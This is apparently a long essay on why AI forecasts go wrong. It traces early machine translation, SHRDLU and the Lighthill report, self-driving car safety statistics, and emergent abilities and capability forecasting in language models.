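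### The committee's verdict

From 1956 the CIA paid for a full-scale project at Georgetown with more than twenty researchers. They examined the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. Six years later, people still had to correct the project's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones.

According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation research in ten years. ALPAC, a committee that advised those agencies, cited a study in which people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics were 21 per cent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

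The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Another listed alternative translations for the reader to choose from, as in radiation "belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil". The committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 program below these samples and noted that the older output was more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

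Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair, because the 1954 program only had to translate the kind of sentences its designers had built it for. He is right, and his objection also shows why readable output was a bad measure of progress. The output became harder to read when researchers moved from selected sentences to real articles, even though the later systems could attempt far more.

John Pierce, the committee's chairman, wrote that "small-scale experiments and work with miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive". He thought researchers would run into the real problems only when they worked with a large enough grammar, dictionary and body of text. He asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year to study language at that scale. But according to Hutchins (1996), the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years.

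### A conversation about blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about coloured blocks on a table. The blocks and table existed only as data in the computer. When Winograd told the program to stack one block on another, it moved the block in the simulation. It queried orders that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about where the blocks were and where they had been.

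SHRDLU worked out the grammar of a sentence and checked its possible meanings against the state of the table, which was much more than matching codes on neighbouring words. The order "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. If no blue pyramid is standing on a block, only the second reading makes sense. SHRDLU had a complete description of its world, so it could settle questions like this by logical proof.

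Winograd chose only the world SHRDLU worked in and let the conversation range freely within it, whereas Garvin had chosen the sentences themselves. That made SHRDLU a far better demonstration, and some researchers who had grown gloomy about AI told James Lighthill that it had revived their optimism. Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, was surveying the field for the Science Research Council, which funded British university research. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he praised Winograd's thesis for its originality but explained why he did not share their optimism.

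Winograd's program worked largely because he had chosen a small world. Even with only blocks to discuss, a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation. A program that talked about a hospital would need a vast number of facts about illness, staff, money and visiting hours, and would have to find the relevant ones for every sentence. Nobody could give it a complete description of a hospital, so it could not settle every ambiguity by proof.

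### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the *combinatorial explosion*, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten options at each step and must find the one sequence that works, three steps give 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, possible paths. The table shows how long a computer would take to check every path at a billion paths a second.

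| Steps | Possible paths | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | about 12 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would manage only three more steps in the same time. A program can therefore solve three-step problems instantly and still be useless on twenty-step ones, and nobody watching it solve the short problems would notice anything wrong.

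The same explosion occurred in translation programs. The system that offered "belts/regions/flanges" gave two to four alternatives at each of eight places in a single clause about orbital flights, so the clause had 5,832 possible versions. A sentence with two such clauses would have about 34 million.

Lighthill found the same pattern across the field. Programs that tried to prove theorems from basic axioms ran out of time, and programs that learned to recognise speech seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. He expected that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" hinder any attempt to extend Winograd's methods to a much wider world. The programs that did work relied on a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". According to an introduction to the archived report, British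 academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied the following year in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1974). He pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. They used *heuristics*, rules of thumb for deciding which options to ignore. A heuristic that cuts ten options to two at each step leaves about a million paths after twenty steps, which the computer in the table could check in a thousandth of a second.

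The heuristic may discard the right option. If it keeps the right option 80 per cent of the time at each step, the correct path survives three steps about half the time, but twenty steps only about 1 per cent of the time. With a heuristic that keeps the right option 99 per cent of the time, the correct path survives twenty steps 82 per cent of the time. The better heuristic succeeds about seventy times as often over twenty steps but only about twice as often over three, so a three-step demonstration barely distinguishes the two.

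McCarthy also criticized his own colleagues. He wrote that much of their work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper announcing it without explaining how the program works. A forecaster can count such a paper as a milestone but can't use it to calculate what a larger problem would require.

In chess, though, the novice programs of the 1950s used an early version of the method that eventually beat the world champion. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1972 Lighthill found that the best programs played like members of an English county club. These programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula based on human expertise. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with a much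 faster and more refined version of that approach in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

### The first-step fallacy

In 1965 Simon went beyond chess and predicted that computers would be able to do any task a human could by 1985. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the field to reach all its important goals within a generation. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, explains that early successes made such claims believable. By 1956 a program could play chess like a novice, by 1964 another could solve algebra word problems, and by 1966 a third, ELIZA, could give a modest imitation of a therapy session.

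The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel saw a mistake in this reasoning and called it the *first-step fallacy*. He knew the field well, as MIT had appointed him in 1951 to study the prospects for machine translation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made the same charge against AI as a whole. The faulty argument runs as follows:

1. A program has done a simple version of a task.
2. The program is therefore some way along a path from the simple version to the full one.
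3. The path goes all the way, so researchers who keep following it will reach the full version.

A demonstration establishes the first statement. The second is plausible if the simple version requires some of the same abilities as the full one. The third is an assumption that the demonstration does not test, because a later obstacle would not have affected the first step.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel illustrated one obstacle to machine translation with a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." English speakers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could choose the right meaning, because that requires knowing the sizes of things, and there is no limit to the facts of that kind a translator might need. Adding words to the Georgetown dictionary would not have supplied those facts.

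The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. She also repeated a joke by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims were like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

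Bernstein used a Moon landing for the opposite purpose, to argue that a record showing no progress can come just before success. Both comparisons work because we know what a Moon landing takes. An engineer in the 1950s could calculate the speed a rocket had to reach, and could see that climbing trees contributed nothing to it. Nobody in 1954 could make a similar calculation for translation, so neither Dostert nor his critics could say whether the program was an early step toward it or an approach that would never get there.

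### Replies to Dreyfus

In papers of 1965 and 1967, Dreyfus claimed that AI had stagnated after its early successes and that its limits lay not far beyond what programs could already do. Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and discourteous reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus never said how he measured stagnation or how much progress would prove him wrong.

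Papert wanted to replace yes-or-no questions with questions of degree. Asking whether computers can play chess is not very useful, because some computers can play to some standard. A better question is how well a program plays and on how large a machine, and then what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". A chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

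Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could solve the problem. Dreyfus assumed, for instance, that a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can instead look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat. This takes at most 20 checks for a list of a million entries.

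Papert was less convincing when he denied any stagnation. He acknowledged only in passing that attempts to translate Russian had run into difficulties, which ALPAC had documented two years earlier. He thought outsiders mistook a maturing field for a stagnant one, and he compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built whole aeroplanes while their successors work on specialised problems and may never build one. Fields do mature this way, but researchers in a field that really was stuck could give the same explanation.

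One can accept that the first-step fallacy is a fallacy and still learn something from a first step. Suppose 20 of 100 methods would eventually reach the goal, and all 20 pass an early test, along with 40 of the other 80. Passing the test then raises a method's chance of eventually reaching the goal from 20 per cent to 33 per cent (20 in 60), which is some evidence, though far from proof. If the designers may choose the test to suit the method, as Garvin did, nearly all the bad methods will pass too, and the chance will stay close to 20 per cent.

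By this standard, SHRDLU deserved more weight than the Georgetown program, because Winograd's choice of world ruled out fewer ways of failing than Garvin's choice of sentences did. The Georgetown demonstration was better evidence for a narrower claim, that a computer could run a translation program at all. Nobody had done that before 1954, and few people had used computers for anything but numbers.

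### Other methods reached the goal

Machines now translate and converse well, and current language models have no trouble with Bar-Hillel's box and pen. These models are neural networks, large mathematical functions that learn from examples, and they get most of their ability from enormous quantities of text. They do not use hand-written codes like Garvin's or a complete logical description of the world like Winograd's. Neural networks became the main method of machine translation in about 2016, roughly sixty years after Dostert suggested that machine translation might be achieved in three to five years.

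The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s were therefore wrong about the dates, and in language processing they were also wrong about the method. But their goal was reachable, which many of their critics had doubted. Lighthill, for example, wrote in 1972 that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

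Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one based on logic and symbols and the other on statistics and models of the brain. The statistical school eventually succeeded where the symbolic one failed, but for decades the symbolic school had the more impressive demonstrations. Anyone judging by these in 1972 would have favored the school that produced SHRDLU. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy listed "sequence extrapolation" among the approaches that researchers had tried and tentatively rejected. He probably meant puzzles such as continuing a series of numbers, but today's language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues.

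Victor Yngve, who ran translation research at MIT, told the ALPAC committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. But he wrote that it needed basic knowledge nobody yet had, and that it was "anybody's guess how soon this knowledge can be obtained". He did expect computers to become cheap enough to make translation economical once it was possible, because he could already see how fast they were improving.

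## Self-driving cars, from first drives to driverless service

The Georgetown translation program handled only sentences its designers had picked for it. Early self-driving cars were tested under harder conditions, on public highways in ordinary traffic, and they mostly succeeded. Yet 25 years passed between a car steering itself nearly all the way across the United States and a public taxi service with nobody at the wheel. Much of the remaining difficulty was in preventing failures too rare to be likely in a demonstration.

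### From Pittsburgh to Phoenix

On 23 July 1995, Carnegie Mellon University researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan. According to the university, a program called RALPH steered for about 98 per cent of the 2,850 miles. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. Later that year a German car drove more than 1,600 kilometres, controlling its speed as well as its steering. It reached 180 kilometres an hour, according to Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*.

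DARPA, the American military's research agency, then held three contests for cars with nobody inside. In 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six completed a course through the streets of a disused air base, with other traffic but no pedestrians.

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and by late 2010 its cars had driven about 140,000 miles on public roads with occasional human help. The RAND statistician Susan Paddock said in remarks published by GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged by 2016 was about 1.3 million miles.

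By then carmakers were announcing dates for self-driving cars. In 2013 Nissan promised them by 2020. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Pomerleau was more cautious in 2015, when he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. He thought commercial vehicles were probably still five or ten years away.

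Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for the ten largest city fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

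This is a real service but still a tiny part of American driving. Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. Its cars also operate only in particular areas, and nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere in all conditions.

### Why 98 per cent was not nearly there

In 2015 the parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles across the United States. The car drove itself 99 per cent of the time, and drivers took over only in very tricky places such as construction zones, according to Durbin (2015), in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. That share was one percentage point higher than the minivan's in 1995, but the Audi also controlled its own speed, which the minivan had not.

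The share is misleading near the top of its range, where small increases correspond to very large differences in reliability. The table converts the share into failures per million miles, assuming a human takes over for one mile after each failure.

| Share of miles without help | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|
| 98% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 |
| 99.9996% | about 4 |
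| 99.999999% | about 0.01 |

Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operates, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The last row of the table is roughly the American rate of road deaths. If every failure led to a crash, a car that improved from 98 to 99.9 per cent of miles without a failure would cut its failures twentyfold, but would need another 250-fold cut to match human drivers. If failures halved every two years, the first stage would take about nine years and the second about sixteen. During those sixteen years, the share of miles without a failure would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

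Most failures do not lead to crashes, and the share of miles a car drives itself does not show how many would. One car might drive 99.9 per cent of its miles alone because it hands over for ten 100-mile snowstorms in every million miles. Another with the same share might need a human to grab the wheel thousands of times, for a few seconds each, to avoid hitting something. The first could run a driverless service in dry weather, but the second could not run one at all. Averages hide rare failures in other technologies too, including language models that usually, but not always, answer a question correctly.

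### The 275-million-mile calculation

Crashes that kill people are so rare that a test fleet may never drive far enough to measure them. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about

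$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, the distance must be long enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

The test is also very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would fail it 95 per cent of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would fail 78 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four. A single death is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous, but it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

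Less serious harm is easier to measure because it happens more often. RAND puts the American rate in 2015 at 78 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a fleet would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury. Ordinary crashes are more common than injuries, so the distance for them is shorter still. But a fleet could be good at avoiding minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to see pedestrians on fast roads at night.

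By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo acknowledges that this is not enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so one or two deaths in Waymo's record would not show whether its fatality rate is lower.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. A company must rely partly on other evidence, such as simulations and staged emergencies, and somebody has to decide when that evidence is good enough. The threshold for starting a driverless service is therefore partly a matter of policy. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a dilemma in making that decision. Early release might save more lives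 in the end because the cars would improve faster, but the public backlash after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

### Counting takeovers in California

For years the main public data came from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report their mileage and their *disengagements*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) describes these as incidents in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a simple score and a tempting way to rank companies.

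A company's rate of disengagements per mile depends heavily on where it drives. A car might need help once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 1,000 miles downtown. If the company increases downtown driving from 10 per cent of its miles to 50 per cent, the rate nearly triples, although the car is no worse. The company may have moved downtown because the car already drove well in the suburbs.

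Companies also had to judge what counted as a concern. One might report every time a driver took the wheel, while another might leave out the times it later decided the car would have coped. Publishing the figures gave companies a reason to make them look good. They could test on easy roads, or tell safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous.

Disengagements no longer work as a measure once a service is driverless, because nobody is in the car to take over. California approved new rules in April 2026, and a draft of them replaced the annual disengagement reports with reports on particular incidents, according to TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions hard braking and immobilized vehicles in its list of changes. Those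 events still need careful definitions, but they do not require a human at the wheel.

### Comparing crashes with human drivers

A better measure for cars already in service is how often they crash compared with human drivers in the same places. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the most recent such comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers.

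The main difficulty was that companies must report far more than human drivers do. Until 2025, a self-driving car scraping its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation was not engaged. They read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. About 22 per cent met that standard or might have met it, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

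Those cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. With so few crashes, the range from chance alone is roughly 60 to 76 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. The 40 per cent reduction is reassuring, because a car that avoided crashes by braking abruptly would probably get hit from behind more often.

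The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4 per cent higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. Waymo's own later comparison of injury crashes supports this, showing a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, the largest of any city.

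Waymo's cars and human drivers also drove on different mixes of roads. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *IIHS权威认证！*. Slower crashes hurt fewer people. Waymo's cars also stayed off freeways, where crashes are much rarer per mile.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, which leaves nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect in a sample of the more serious crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies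 that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

The companies also write the crash reports themselves. Jang used an AI model to identify from the reports which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other vehicle, but the model's output matched this in only 7. Jang thinks the companies' wording influenced the output. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of reports, so the wording may have influenced them too.

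None of these problems seems large enough to account for a 68 per cent difference, and the unreported human crashes probably make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. Waymo has since reported results over more than five times the distance, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

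These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers counted 50 relevant crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox but could not calculate crash rates.

### What a forecaster could have measured in 2010

Crash rates would have been little help to a forecaster in 2010. At the human rate, Google's 140,000 miles would have produced about 0.6 crashes, and safety drivers were there to prevent them. The forecaster would have needed to know how often the cars would have crashed without those drivers. Google could estimate this by simulating what the car would have done each time if the driver had not taken over. It could also measure how fast the cars were improving by repeating the estimate every year on the same roads.

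Suppose the 2010 cars would have crashed once every 1,000 miles. Matching human drivers would then have required a 250-fold improvement, or about eight halvings of the crash rate. The cars would reach that level in 2018 if the rate halved every year, and in 2026 if it halved every two years. A forecaster who chose the right indicator could still have been wrong by eight years because of a modest error about the pace of improvement.

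There was also reason to expect progress to slow, because engineers fix the common failures first, which they see every day. A failure that happens once in 10 million miles had a 12 per cent chance of appearing in the 1.3 million miles the leading developer had driven by 2016. Simulations help with dangers somebody has thought of, but engineers usually discover the others by driving more miles. Anyone who extrapolated from the early rate of improvement would therefore have expected driverless cars too soon.

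This probably explains the companies' mistakes better than a poor choice of indicator does. Carmakers had their own records of failures and did not need to rely on the share of miles driven without help. Outsiders used the wrong indicator when they took a share of 98 or 99 per cent to mean that the work was nearly finished. Nobody published consistent figures on dangerous failures through the 2010s, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each error contributed.

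The forecasts for 2020 were also less wrong about the first service than about how widely it would spread. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix that year, within the range Pomerleau gave in 2015. But a service in one city was not evidence that a million robotaxis would soon follow, because each new area has different roads and needs more cars. By late July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 380,000 miles without a human driver, according to 快科技, less than Waymo's fleet was driving in a day.

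## Language models whose scores stayed near zero and then rose fast

People more often underestimated how close language models were to their next achievement than overestimated it. Scores on hard tasks stayed near zero while the models steadily improved, then rose so fast that most forecasts put the next achievement too late. By contrast, a car that steers itself for 98 per cent of a journey can look nearly finished when it is not.

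### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins the result, as in a long calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability

$$P = p^{50}$$

The table applies the same rule to a shorter task and a longer one.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
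|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 90 to 95 per cent halves its mistakes but adds only about 7 points to its score on the 50-step task. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent adds 53 points. Someone who tested only 50-step tasks would see the model fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed, while someone who tested 500-step tasks would still see scores near zero at 99 per cent. The protected bits in Google's laboratory improved even more sharply for a related reason.

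A short test can hide early progress completely. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right has about a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions of 50 steps each, the same score as a model that cannot do a single step.

Real mistakes are not independent, and a model can sometimes find and correct its own. If it corrects nine in ten, its reliability on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and its score on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 per cent to 61 per cent. A model's score can therefore jump when it learns to check its work, even if it gets no better at performing the steps.

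### The debate over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such jumps. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They measured a model's size by the computation used to train it and by its number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives figures for three-digit addition alone. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

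A flat score could also mislead the people who built the models. In the Word in Context test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without that change.

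Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that were true in general, a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. If a test gives credit only when every token is correct, the score follows the same rule as the 50-step task, with the length of the answer in place of the number of steps. If each answer in the addition test had three digits and the mistakes were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of individual digits right. The per-digit scores still rise fast, but they do not suggest that the smaller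 models were unable to add.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a different way. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24 per cent and a wrong one 30 per cent scores nothing on that question. A slightly better model that gives the right option 28 per cent and the wrong one 26 per cent might get full marks.

Over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under one of two scoring rules, multiple choice or an exact match with the right answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, the sudden rise became fairly smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also deliberately produced new jumps by applying strict scoring to networks that process images.

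Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found that models too small to score above chance still assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers. But they thought this explained only some of the jumps, and it did not let them predict when the next jump would come.

Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar objection about a test of unscrambling words. Scores based on the number of wrong tokens hardly separated easy questions from hard ones and were only loosely related to the number of exact answers, which is probably what people care about.

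Some jumps still appear when the scoring gives partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured the probability that models gave to the right answers on two large multiple-choice exams during training. That probability still rose suddenly once the models' *loss*, their average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

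Two later studies in Berti and colleagues' survey help explain how jumps and smooth trends can both occur. At each size, Zhao and colleagues trained at least 200 small models that differed only in the random choices made in training. Near the size at which the ability appeared, most models either learned the task or failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. Sun and Wang looked at how thousands of public models did on twelve tests and found no sharp transitions.

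The strict score is still the right one for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends on complete success, such as getting every digit of an invoice right. The smoother measures are more useful before a model reaches the threshold, because they show improvement that the strict score misses.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Before it finished training GPT-4, which it released in 2023, OpenAI used a smoother measure to predict how often the model would pass a set of programming tests. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the prediction was accurate.

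The method relied on the logarithm of the pass rate. For the 50-step task,

$$-\ln P = -50 \ln p \approx 50(1-p)$$

so the quantity on the left is roughly proportional to the error rate on each step. When the score goes from 0.5 to 8 to 61 to 95 per cent, this quantity falls from 5.3 to 2.6 to 0.5 to 0.05. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores already knows that the errors have halved.

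Forecasting from the logarithm of the success rate works only if the smaller models succeed occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had a small model attempt a problem repeatedly until it passed, which lets researchers measure success rates far below 1 per cent. In the same year, Snell, Klein and Zhong gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the jump appear at smaller sizes. In some cases they could then predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is much shorter than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's forecast, but they were predicting abilities that the smaller models did not yet show.

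Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a single model would develop *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, during training. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a model can use induction to predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Howe used its formation as the warning sign.

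Thirty small models that differed only in their random choices learned induction between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The warning sign appeared about 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15 per cent of the training steps up to that point, and it ranked the models almost perfectly by when they would learn induction. The training loss ranked them equally well but only 50 steps ahead, so it was detecting a change already under way.

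Howe calibrated the forecasts on half of the models and tested them on the other half. Each forecast gave a 300-step window, compared with a spread of 1,750 steps across all the models, and all 15 test models learned induction inside their window. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on a wider model, where it was right for 10 models out of 10, and on a different artificial language, where it was right for 9 out of 10.

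Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because the network was too shallow. The warning sign never appeared in those models. But when Howe designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for other reasons, all ten models that could not learn induction gave a false alarm. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required early signs of the ability in the model's output.

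The fixed interval of 975 steps failed when Howe slowed the learning. A proportional rule worked better, because the warning sign came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability in all the settings tried. In a final test with a new learning rate, the rule was right for all five models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time would get all five right about once in six attempts.

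Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models. The experiments covered one ability, in networks with only two layers, and researchers already knew which component formed first. Nobody knows of such a component for most abilities that worry people. A company training a leading model also has only one run to study, and no versions that it deliberately prevented from learning the ability.

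### From school arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

The sharpest rise has been in mathematics, where a single mistake can make the whole answer wrong. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that asking models to write out their reasoning helped with school word problems only once the models reached about 100 billion parameters. Two years later Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.4 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of primary-school mathematics.

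In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls people saying in 2023 that the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 the models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students.

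Olympiad problems need ingenuity but little advanced knowledge. The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath to test both, with original problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models solved under 2 per cent of them when Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024. They reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

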